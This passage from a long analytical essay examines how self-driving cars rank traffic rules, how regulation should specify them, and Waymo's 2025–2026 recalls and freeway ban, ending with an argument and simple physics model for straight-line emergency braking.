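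Veer and colleagues use a = 2.01. With three rules, the rewards are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, and the two lower rules together are worth only 6.05. These are the totals for the parked van:

| Option | Clearance, then progress, then lane keeping | Clearance, then lane keeping, then progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 10.13 | **12.16** |
| Cross the line | **12.16** | 10.13 |
| Squeeze past | 6.05 | 6.05 |

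A small extra term rewards trajectories that satisfy the rules by a wider margin. It can break ties but is too small to overturn the ranking.

The planner first compares 7,776 rough trajectories made from combinations of accelerating, braking and steering. It refines the best one, carries out its first step and plans again. Each round of planning took about a tenth of a second on a powerful desktop computer. Veer and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation, with six rules for ordinary roads. Avoiding collisions ranked first, then not crossing a solid line, then not crossing a dashed one. Keeping a minimum speed of 2 m/s ranked near the bottom.

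In three of their scenarios, a stationary vehicle blocks the car's lane. When the car is going too fast to stop and the next lane has a gap, it crosses the dashed line. When another vehicle fills that gap, it crosses the solid line and passes on the shoulder. When it is going slowly enough to stop, it stops, because this breaks only the minimum-speed rule. The planner chooses braking here because of how the rules are ranked, not because it has a special instruction to brake when in doubt.

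### When every option is a collision

The reward has a weakness in crashes because it depends mainly on whether the car satisfies each rule, and much less on how badly it breaks one. If every available trajectory ends in a collision, they all fail the top rule, and the choice depends on the lower rules. A car could then choose a hard impact within its lane over a gentler one across a solid line. The ranking that Censi and colleagues use avoids this problem, as long as the collision rule measures severity, because it ranks trajectories first by how badly they break the top rule.

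Their collision experiment also shows how much the choice of path depends on what that top rule measures. They gave a test car's planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres away, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could slow by at most 3.5 m/s each second, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop even if the other vehicles had stood still.

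When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake and the predicted impact was slower. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two, giving priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault over avoiding those caused by somebody else. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

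The planner assumed maximum braking in both versions, so the ranking affected only the steering. In the second version, the car hits at a higher speed if that avoids being at fault. There may be good reasons for this, such as not involving a driver who has done nothing wrong, a principle the German Commission also favoured. But the ranking also protects the manufacturer from liability, so Goodall's argument for agreeing on rules openly applies to it as well.

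It is hard to tell how widely cars on public roads use rulebooks. Censi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. But they caution in a footnote that the functions they describe do not necessarily represent the company's current or future products.

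### Strict ranking or weights

A strict ranking forbids trade-offs between ranks. Leon Sütfeld, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, objects that this can produce absurd results. Suppose a dog runs into the road, and the car can avoid hitting it only by a manoeuvre with a tiny risk of mildly injuring a person. If human safety ranks strictly above animal life, the car has to hit the dog.

The alternative is to weight each harm and add up the results, as in Goodall's expected-severity formula. Suppose, using invented figures, that the dog's death counts as 5 points, a mild injury counts as 10, and sparing the dog carries a one-in-a-million risk of that injury. The expected harm is then 5 points for hitting the dog and 0.00001 for sparing it, so the car spares the dog.

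The objection also applies to cases that don't involve dogs. Almost any movement of a car puts somebody at slightly more risk than leaving it parked. If the top rule required the car to minimise every risk to people, and making progress ranked below it, the car would never set off.

Defenders of a strict ranking can reply that a rule doesn't have to count every risk. The clearance rule in the nuTonomy experiments, for example, penalises a car only for passing closer than a set distance. An engineer could likewise make the car ignore any risk of mild injury below one in 100,000. Both options would then tie on human safety, so the car would follow the next rule and spare the dog.

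Thresholds also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose the number, which is the kind of judgement that a strict ranking seemed to avoid. The car's behaviour also changes abruptly at the threshold. It avoids the dog at a risk of 0.9 in 100,000 and kills it at 1.1, although prediction software can hardly distinguish those risks. If the estimate fluctuates around the threshold, the car could switch plans halfway through a manoeuvre.

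Below the threshold, the car ignores the risk, so it would accept a risk of 0.9 in 100,000 for a slightly smoother ride. An engineer can add a rule, ranked below animal life but above comfort, to reduce the remaining risk. Small risks also add up. If each of the roughly 8,000 robotaxis in service in 2025 took a risk of one in 100,000 once a day, they would injure about 29 people a year.

Ignoring small differences in risk between options can make the ranking circular. Suppose options A, B and C carry risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in 100,000, and each gives a smoother ride than the one before. If the car ignores differences below one in 100,000, B ranks above A and C ranks above B on comfort. But A ranks above C on safety, because their risks differ by more than one in 100,000. No option is then best, so a threshold has to apply to each option separately.

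Weights avoid these sudden jumps, but they let any concern be traded against any other. If a planner adds up clearance and delay, a long enough delay can justify passing a cyclist too closely. Weighted sums are also less interpretable and harder to diagnose than a ranking, according to Veer and colleagues. With a ranking, an engineer can usually identify the rule that allowed a close pass, which is much harder in a sum of 15 terms with weights learned from data.

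The reward that Veer and colleagues use is a weighted sum, yet it reproduces a strict ranking. The mathematical form therefore matters less than whether many small gains can add up to outweigh a serious harm.

In Censi and colleagues' system, rules at different ranks never trade off, but an engineer can merge rules at the same rank into a weighted sum. In one experiment, they merged a rule against changing lanes near a junction with a rule against turning sharply, and altering the weight changed the car's path. This seems the most sensible arrangement, because few people would let comfort outweigh a serious injury, but people routinely trade one kind of discomfort for another. Somebody still has to decide which rules share a rank, and Sütfeld's dog example shows that this can be difficult even for a ranking as widely accepted as people above animals.

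Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* that legality, efficiency and comfort conflict on ordinary trips, and that current planners typically rely on rigid rules that struggle to balance them. Their criticism applies to the parked van, because a car that always ranks lane keeping above progress will wait behind the van until it moves, even if the other lane is empty.

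### The Highway Code as a program

Programmers can also start from the rules that human drivers already learn. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, encoded the UK Highway Code in Prolog, a programming language built on logical facts and rules. They went through all 307 rules by hand, leaving out some that make no sense for an automated vehicle, such as the advice not to wear tinted glasses in poor visibility, and splitting others into parts. The program contains 313 rules.

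Each rule lists a context (standard or emergency), what the car must believe about its surroundings, what it must intend to do, and the actions that follow. The car sends the program its context, beliefs and intentions, and the program returns the actions from every rule that matches. For example, a car that believes visibility is seriously reduced must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights. A sample query about a red light took roughly a thousandth of a second.

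The labels come from the Code, where "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice. The program does not check whether the actions it returns are compatible, so the car has to resolve any conflicts. Collenette and colleagues suggest that a "must" should normally beat a "should", and that the car may choose which of two conflicting "should" rules to follow, if either. This gives the rules two priority levels, with no ranking within each level. They do not say what happens when two "must" rules conflict, but they think there are few enough "must" rules to check for contradictions in advance.

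The Code also ranks instructions more finely. A police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. Collenette and colleagues noticed this ranking but did not program it explicitly.

Collenette and colleagues tested the program with simulated cars on a simple grid. One car followed all the advice. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" rules and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible. It obeyed traffic lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. They would have failed it on a driving test, even though it broke none of the "must" rules they had made specific enough to check. A car that puts legal duties first therefore still needs a good way to choose among the advisory rules.

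Some legal duties are also too vague to program. The Code requires drivers to be considerate, so the program gives the car a rule to show consideration for others. Nobody has defined a score for consideration, and Collenette and colleagues set the problem aside.

### Who should write the numbers

Sütfeld, his colleague Joshua Bronson and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair think regulators should not leave such problems to manufacturers. They make this case in a 2025 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, whose abstract appears in SAFER's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025). They analyse what European Union and German rules require of an automated vehicle in three traffic scenarios where ethical, legal and practical claims conflict.

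They conclude that the rules are incomplete and exceptionally vague. The rules also disregard how the software works, since a car sees its surroundings imperfectly and can only estimate what will happen next. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Software needs precise logical and numerical instructions, so somebody has to translate the law into them.
2. The legal language is so ambiguous that it does not limit the translation in any meaningful way.
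3. If regulators do not provide the translation, manufacturers will have to.
4. The translation includes ethical decisions that affect public safety, and private companies should not make those.
5. Regulators therefore need to improve the rules so that they guide the software directly.

German law's priority for human life is an example of the second step. An engineer could write this priority as a strict ranking or as a very large weight, and the two can lead to different choices when the risk to a person is tiny.

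*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) supports the complaint about vagueness. It reports ambiguous and even contradictory wording in the German rules, which creates significant legal uncertainty for developers. It describes Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as the most consistent of the regulations it covers, but also as generic. Under that Act, a vehicle travels legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, but a programmer would need to know how low that is.

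The new United Nations regulation may not satisfy Sütfeld and his co-authors either. The law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* describes it as technology-neutral and performance-based. Such rules usually set a required level of safety and let a system's makers decide how to reach it, so the makers probably still do much of the translation.

The fourth step is the strongest part of the argument, because a company that decides how much risk a cyclist should bear for a passenger's convenience is deciding for people who never bought its product. The fifth step is more open to doubt, because regulators usually know less about a car's sensors than its makers do, and a number written into law can be wrong and slow to change. Vague wording at least lets a court deal with a situation nobody foresaw.

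Censi and colleagues suggest a division of labour that would meet part of this worry. National or global regulations would set the most important rules and priorities, especially on safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then rank a pair of rules that the official rulebook leaves unranked, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes can reverse a preference the official rulebook already sets between two outcomes. A regulator could therefore publish a short ranking and check that each company had only added to it.

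The guarantee covers new rules only if they are added at the bottom of the ranking. If a newly discovered hazard required a rule near the top, the regulator would have to revise the official rulebook. Manufacturers also decide how to order any pair of rules that the regulator leaves unranked. If the official version put clearance first and left lane keeping and progress unranked, one company's cars could stop behind the parked van while another's crossed the line, and both would comply.

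## Why a fixed set of rules leaves gaps

If a car's designers never decided whether staying in its lane matters more than making progress, its rules have a gap when it meets the parked van. Rules can leave other kinds of gaps too, and each kind needs a different fix. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, encountered several of them between September 2025 and November 2026. Many of the details come from recall reports that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, so they are the company's own account of its mistakes.

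### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a situation that no rule covers. Suppose a fallen tree leaves room for one car at a time, and traffic is waiting on both sides. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that people settle this by nodding and waving to each other. Goodall's sample rules don't determine who goes first, because nobody gets hurt either way.

Two rules can also conflict. A driver who has stopped for a school bus must wait until its red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds away. Waymo had also designed its cars not to delay priority vehicles, which included school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus, detected that they might be blocking it, and drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions.

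A rule's wording does not always settle whether it applies. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which probably concerns the same crash, places it in Austin, Texas, and gives a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries. Drivers have to obey an officer's signal, but the rule does not specify how long a signal lasts once the officer is out of sight, though most people would assume it lasts until somebody waves them on.

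Finally, a rule can be clear when the facts are uncertain. A car should not drive into water that is too deep for it, but a camera shows only the surface. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars on faster roads that slowed down but did not stop after detecting that a lane might be too flooded to cross.

Better sensors would help only with uncertain facts, such as the depth of the water, which determines whether the car should stop. They could show exactly where the officer was standing behind the traffic, but not whether his last signal counted.

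Real incidents are not always easy to classify. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a conflict between rules, and the second a mistake about the facts.

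### A clear rule with the wrong answer

Rules can also fail when the car detects no gap. Sometimes a rule clearly applies and the facts are known, but following the rule is still a mistake.

Nick Reed and colleagues argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles: breaking traffic rules for road safety* (2021) that automated vehicles sometimes need to break traffic rules to minimise risk. They discuss two examples, speeding and mounting the pavement.

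The figures in this speeding example are invented. A car is overtaking a lorry that is doing 80 km/h on a two-lane road with a limit of 90. The car needs to gain another 30 metres to pull in safely, and it cannot drop back because another vehicle has filled the space behind the lorry. An oncoming car doing 90 appears 400 metres away.

| Speed of the overtaking car | Time to gain 30 metres | Distance that the two cars close in that time |
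|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h (legal) | 10.8 seconds | 540 metres |
| 100 km/h (illegal) | 5.4 seconds | 285 metres |

At the speed limit, the overtaking car meets the oncoming car before getting back into its lane. If it goes 10 km/h over the limit, it gets back in time, even allowing a moment to speed up.

A rulebook like the one Censi and colleagues describe can handle this, because it ranks avoiding a collision above keeping to the speed limit. But Sütfeld's objection to strict rankings applies when the danger is slight. If everyone on a motorway is driving 10 km/h over the limit, and keeping to it would slightly raise the risk of being hit from behind, a car with this ranking will speed too.

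Rule writers often deal with such cases by adding an exception. The UK Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to reach a property lawfully or in an emergency. This lets a car mount an empty pavement to avoid a head-on crash. The exception improves the rule, but it is sometimes unclear what counts as an emergency. The word could cover an ambulance stuck behind the car, or only a danger to the car itself.

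Reed and colleagues conclude that neither existing traffic rules nor a special set of rules would suit automated vehicles. They want governments to define "ethical goal functions" with input from citizens. A goal function scores outcomes by how good or bad they are, and the car looks for the best available score instead of checking a list of forbidden acts. This removes the need to foresee every exception, but it still requires a way to set the scores, as Goodall's severity formula does.

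### The freeway ban of November 2026

Software that drives well most of the time can fail in unusual situations, as Waymo's did in late 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the dates, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* gives the locations.

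The police were carrying out a traffic break, or rolling road block. Hogan explains that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This clears a stretch of road ahead for people removing debris or dealing with an accident. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the Waymo car went briefly onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked the shoulder too.

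Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before he moved to California, and the first one confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway, because it was swerving with its lights on and he obviously wasn't meant to pass it. He thinks the incident exposes a general weakness of fixed rules, since driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following, and the police were making up a temporary rule on the spot.

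The rules may already have covered this case, though. Drivers have to obey the police, so the difficulty may have been whether zigzagging counts as an order not to pass. Whether the rule was missing or unclear, a programmer could fix the problem by adding an instruction about traffic breaks, but somebody first has to know that they exist.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present. CBS News reports that the department noted the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrections Waymo had made following similar incidents in May. The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

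The company filed two recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other junctions where a person directs traffic, as in the crash on 8 May. Each appears to cover all 4,488 driverless vehicles in the fleet. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

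These incidents show that one company's software had gaps or wrong priorities after years of work, but they do not show that every possible set of rules must have them. Three arguments might establish that broader claim.

### Asimov's laws behind the wheel

Goodall starts with Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, rewritten for cars. The first law forbids an automated vehicle from injuring a human or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless this would break the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless this would break either of the other two. Goodall notes that Asimov wrote the original laws for fiction, to show how such a system goes wrong.

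Goodall argues that the first law, taken literally, would forbid sudden braking even to avoid a collision, because the braking could give the passengers whiplash. A car might also never leave the driveway, since entering traffic carries some risk of injuring somebody.

The rules fail in different ways in the two examples. In the braking case, the first law conflicts with itself. It forbids both options, because a car that doesn't brake allows a person to come to harm through inaction, so the car has no permitted action. The driveway case is closer to a clear rule that gives the wrong answer. The car may stay at home, at least if nobody urgently needs to get to hospital, but this makes it useless. Goodall's default is also a problem here, since a literal ban on harm would rule out hard braking.

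None of this proves much about rules in general. The laws fail because they treat every harm alike and don't allow even small risks. An engineer can fix the braking example by programming the car to choose the lesser harm, as Goodall's own Phase 1 does.

He argues more broadly that adding and clarifying rules is "somewhat futile", because vehicles will keep encountering new situations, freak accidents, new road designs and upgrades to their systems. He also thinks this approach would require someone to decide, with absolute moral authority, what is right in every situation on the road.

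The point about upgrades turned out to be a good prediction. Before August 2025, Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, and it had not made them drive past school buses. Then Waymo released an update that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars began to classify themselves as blocking the bus, so the two instructions conflicted without anyone adding or changing a rule.

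This argument from experience gives good reason to expect that today's rules will miss something next year, but it does not rule out a finite set that misses nothing. A short rule can cover an unlimited number of situations. For example, "Choose the trajectory with the lowest expected harm" covers every situation in which a car can estimate harm. The problem with this rule is that it would make the car hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet lowers the expected harm.

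### Hart's open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. He called this feature of rules their open texture. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers a family car, but it's less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor.

He traced the problem to two limits on the people who make rules. They cannot foresee every combination of facts that will come up, so they never decide what they want to happen in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet and had cars and motorcycles in mind. They never considered whether a child's enjoyment of a toy car was worth some noise.

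A rule to stay out of closed lanes has the same problem. Its author was probably thinking of cones, barriers and signs. Behind a rolling road block, the police have closed the lanes for a few minutes, but there are no cones and the map shows the lanes as open. The author could immediately say how the rule should apply here, but the answer isn't clear from the wording alone.

Precise numbers leave fewer doubtful cases. A limit of 45 km/h leaves hardly any, whereas "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves many. Hart warned that a rule that settles cases in advance also covers some that its makers would have wanted to leave out, such as the overtaking car. Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's argument, doubted that even the clear cases depend on words alone. He imagined that local patriots wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial.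 The truck is a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think that the rule against vehicles was meant to exclude it.

Open texture may not prove that every finite set of rules is inadequate. Hart accepted that rules could settle everything beforehand in a world with a finite number of features, if people knew all of them and all their combinations. He thought our world was plainly not like that, but a planner works in one that is close to it. The perception software passes the planner a limited list of object types, positions and speeds, stored to a limited precision, so engineers could in principle give every possible input an answer.

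If the software labels construction zones before the planner applies its rule, the rule is clear, but the doubtful cases remain at the labelling stage. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a construction zone. Three cones beside a lane might mark one, or a lorry might have dropped them. A parked digger with nobody near it might mean work has finished for the day.

Hart's argument is stronger than Goodall's because it explains why the patching never seems to end. Rule writers will keep leaving some cases undecided because they don't yet know those cases exist. But since the argument depends on human ignorance, it doesn't prove that an adequate finite set of rules is impossible. It also doesn't show that doubtful cases are common, and a car could drive for months without meeting one.

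### Dancy and the empty lane

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on moral principles. His main premise is holism about reasons, the idea that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another.

Holism is easy to see outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue.

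Driving has many similar cases. An empty lane on a busy freeway is usually a good reason to move into it, but if police are holding traffic back or cones separate the lane from the others, it is a reason to stay out. A car that slows down near a junction may be letting you go first, which is a reason to move, or its driver may have seen a child, which is a reason to stop. A planner that gives an empty lane a fixed positive weight will sometimes favor moving into it when it should stay out.

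Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can reply that the principle left out a condition. The full version would be that an empty lane is a reason to move into it if the lane is open to traffic. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts as a reason. Holism would then be compatible with rules that include their conditions.

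A particularist will answer that the conditions need further conditions. For example, a lane that is open to traffic may still be a bad choice if an ambulance is about to need it. But a long list of conditions can still be finite. Dancy's premise that a reason can change from case to case doesn't imply that it changes in unlimited ways, especially within something as narrow as driving.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith make another generalist reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People use a limited number of examples to learn right from wrong, then apply what they learned to new cases. If right actions had no pattern in common, it would be hard to explain how anyone does this. So there must be a pattern, and a finite brain can pick it up.

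This is a good argument that some finite system could be adequate, but it doesn't show that anyone could write that system down. A particularist could agree that people learn a pattern but deny that they can state it in terms a computer could check. Goodall draws a similar lesson from machine translation, where programs that learned from examples did much better than the rules of language that experts had spent years writing out. He concludes that learning is useful when people cannot articulate the rules, which is why his Phase 2 adds a neural network. A neural network is also finite, but a regulator cannot read it and approve it as a set of rules.

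If Dancy is right about holism, short rules with fixed weights are unreliable, and adequate rules will need many conditions. He doesn't prove that a finite set of rules must fail. But even if the generalists are right and adequate principles exist, nobody may have found them yet, and undiscovered principles are little more help to an engineer with a release date than having none.

### Complete as a program

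There is an easy way to leave no situation without an instruction, which is to add "otherwise, brake". Write R for the original rules and s for a situation as the software represents it. In some situations R gives an action, and in others it gives none. The new program f is then:

f(s) = R(s) if the rules give an action for s, and f(s) = brake if they do not.

A program is complete if it gives an instruction for every input. The program f does this however many situations there are, including ones nobody foresaw, so in this sense Goodall's default solves the problem of incompleteness with one line of code.

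Adding "otherwise, brake" makes the program complete, but so would adding "otherwise, sound the horn" or "otherwise, accelerate", so completeness is no reason to prefer braking. A set of rules is morally adequate only if the instruction it gives in each situation is acceptable. To show that a program with braking as the default is adequate, somebody has to argue that braking is acceptable in the situations the other rules don't cover, and that depends on what braking does in those situations.

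The default also doesn't change any answer that R already gives. If R requires the overtaking car to keep to 90 km/h, so does f. A default only fills gaps, so it can't correct a rule that gives a clear but wrong answer.

The braking default also has a limit: it takes over only when the software registers that its rules have failed. In the school bus cases, there was a real conflict, but the software had a way to resolve it and the cars drove on. When a car fails to recognise a construction zone, the software registers no uncertainty that would trigger the default. Waymo has not explained in detail why its car tried to pass the rolling road block, but the software evidently found a path that it classed as acceptable. An instruction to brake when in doubt would probably have made no difference in any of these incidents.

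Braking by default might have helped in two of the other cases. The cars on flooded roads had detected that the lane might be impassable, and the default would have stopped them, as the recall report implies they should have done. The car that lost sight of the police officer was already stationary. If its software had treated a hidden officer as a source of doubt, it would have stayed where it was and avoided the crash. So the default can help when a car detects that it is uncertain. How often that happens depends more on the perception software than on the rules.

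### More rules or fewer roads

Designers can add or change rules as they discover gaps, or narrow the operational design domain so that the car avoids the places where its rules fail. Both approaches are reasonable, and Waymo has used both.

Each new rule takes more work to check than the last, because it can conflict with any rule already in the set. A set of 15 rules, like nuTonomy's, has 105 pairs, and a set of 200 has 19,900. Most pairs never interact, and sorting the rules into priority groups saves a lot of work, but the school bus recall shows that a pair can seem harmless until another part of the software changes.

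Somebody also has to discover the gap, and on public roads that often takes an incident. Hogan expects engineers to solve such problems as they come, "recall by recall", much as people learn to drive. The comparison is partly fair. One update can correct thousands of cars, which is far better than correcting learners one at a time, but all those cars share the mistake until then. The construction workers and schoolchildren who bear the risk also have not agreed to take part.

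Waymo's repairs so far have had mixed results:

| Problem | Repair | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Driving past school buses | A software update in November 2025 that stopped the cars putting other vehicles' progress above staying stopped | In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed |
| Flooded lanes | Tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April 2026, as an interim measure | In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets |
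| Freeway construction zones | Updates in June 2026 to recognise zones better, give them more priority and slow down near them | More closed-lane incidents in October and November, then the California ban |
| Police directing traffic | An update completed on 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

The Straits Times reports that most of the school bus violations under examination happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The new ranking may still have been right, because the cars may have failed to recognise some buses or the update may have missed a separate fault. In either case, correcting the order of two rules would not have been enough to prevent the violations.

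Narrowing the domain is faster, because a company can remove a type of road before it understands what went wrong there. The current remedy for closed freeway lanes is to keep the cars off all freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* describes how this could affect routes, ride times, and prices relative to Uber or Lyft in a state like California.

The ban can also reduce safety, because passengers who give up on a slower robotaxi may go back to a human driver. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than people do. The figure is the company's own and doesn't isolate freeways, but if the cars are safer at all on the trips they lose, the ban gives up some of that benefit. But the DMV also had to consider workers standing in closed lanes, whose risk could easily be missed in an average over all crashes.

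Narrowing the domain also requires a boundary that the car can recognise before crossing it. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map, but the map does not include a flooded lane or one that the police closed two minutes ago. NHTSA describes the tighter weather limits as an interim remedy, and they depend on forecasts and observations that will sometimes be wrong. To be safe, the company has to exclude a much larger area than the hazard, such as a whole city during heavy rain. Even a car confined to a few quiet streets by daylight will eventually meet a fallen tree or a police officer with a raised hand.

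## Braking when a collision is imminent

Sometimes a car is a second or two from a collision and its rules don't cover the situation. Goodall wanted the car to brake and evade, but he gave no reason for doing either. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Rebecca Davnall (2019) defends braking but rejects evading. She thinks a car that is about to crash should make an emergency stop in a straight line, whatever is in front of it.

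Engineers had suggested this before. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's X project and said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". But she found nobody who had developed the idea in detail.

### Davnall's argument

Davnall starts from a simplified dilemma in which a properly serviced car detects an imminent collision. It will hit one thing if it brakes in a straight line and another if it swerves while braking, and neither is a road vehicle. In one of her examples, taken from the philosopher Fiona Woollard, three drunken pedestrians stumble in front of a car doing 40 mph. The car can miss them only by swerving into a wall, which endangers its passengers, a mother and child.

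On a real road, unlike in a philosopher's version of this case, nobody knows in advance who will die. Most crashes kill no one, and a small change in speed or angle can decide how badly a pedestrian is injured. Some people also leap aside, while others freeze. So the car has to choose between two risks, and Davnall argues that this changes the moral question itself.

Davnall argues here against Derek Parfit's view that we can first ask which acts would be wrong if we knew all the facts, and deal with risk afterwards. She uses Barbara Fried's example of a city deciding whether to build a sports stadium. Construction always carries a small risk of killing a worker, but the city has to decide how much to spend on safety, not whether a life is worth some sport. Similarly, two crashes that seem equally bad may not be equally bad choices if one is a controlled stop and the other could go wrong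 in many ways.

A car can slow down or turn only by pushing against the road through its tyres. While a tyre rolls, the patch touching the road is momentarily still and grips better than it would if it were sliding. This grip has an upper limit, which Davnall compares to a budget shared by braking and steering. If the two together exceed it, the tyre starts to slide and grips less.

The obstacle in Davnall's dilemma is closer than the car's stopping distance, so any swerve that misses it has to be sharp. A sharp swerve risks a skid, and a skidding car is harder for other people to predict and may spin. A spinning car may hit something with its side instead of its front, where the crumple zone is. Davnall cites figures from D. C. Richards for car drivers in crashes that change the car's speed by 30 mph. The death rate is about 3% in frontal impacts and 25% in side impacts. Even if the car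 doesn't skid, steering uses grip that the car could have used for braking, so any collision happens at a higher speed.

A swerve could still be worth these risks if the thing straight ahead were much worse to hit. But the car would have to know that, and Davnall doubts that it could:

- Its sensors look at a crowd from the side, so they can miss people standing behind others.
- They cannot tell a drunk pedestrian from an ill one, or reliably judge who is frail.
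- Children who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement, into the path of the swerve.
- A flat-looking verge may hide a ditch, and a patch of road may have less grip than the rest.

Networked databases could supply some of the personal details. But a crash leaves no time to look them up, so every car would have to constantly collect them about everyone nearby. Davnall objects to the loss of privacy and expects that wealthier pedestrians would find ways to feed the system false data.

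She concludes that the car should brake in a straight line. Doing so also makes the car easier for others to predict, and gives its makers a reasonable defence in court because road law already favours the emergency stop.

Her solution covers only a single vehicle with working brakes that is about to hit something other than a road vehicle. She thinks the assumption about brakes is fair, since a self-driving car can monitor them and require a service long before they fail. Bends are harder to handle, because a car that brakes in a straight line on a bend may leave its lane. She answers that cars take tight bends slowly, which shortens their stopping distance and leaves some grip for steering. Designers can also make a car slow down wherever an emergency stop might carry it out of its lane.

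### How much room each manoeuvre needs

Davnall's case against swerving depends on how sharp the swerve has to be, which a simple model can roughly estimate. The model treats the car as a point on a dry, straight road and the obstacle as stationary. The car can brake at 7 m/s², losing 7 m/s of speed every second, or accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². Either response starts at once, because the model leaves out the time the software needs to detect the obstacle.

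*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a formula for how far a car has to move aside: half its own width, plus half the obstacle's width, plus a safety margin. If both are 1.8 metres wide and the margin is 20 centimetres, the answer is 2 metres. For a car travelling at v metres per second, this gives:

stopping distance = v² / (2 × 7)

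swerving distance = v × √(2 × 2 / 5) ≈ 0.9v

The car stops in about 14 metres from 50 km/h and about 64 metres from 108 km/h. Moving 2 metres sideways takes 0.9 seconds at any speed, during which the car travels about 12 metres at 50 km/h and 27 metres at 108 km/h. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to it. Above roughly 45 km/h, the car therefore needs less room to steer round the obstacle than to stop before it, which supports Goodall's "brake and evade".

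Steering helps only if the obstacle appears between those two distances. The car can stop in time if the obstacle is further away, and will hit it whether it brakes or steers if it is nearer. At 50 km/h, the stretch where steering helps is about 1.4 metres long, and the car crosses it in a tenth of a second. At 108 km/h, the stretch is 37 metres long, and the car takes more than a second to cross it.

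Braking is still worth a lot when it cannot prevent the crash. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and has 10 metres left. Braking cuts its impact speed to about 26 km/h:

√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 10) ≈ 7.3 m/s

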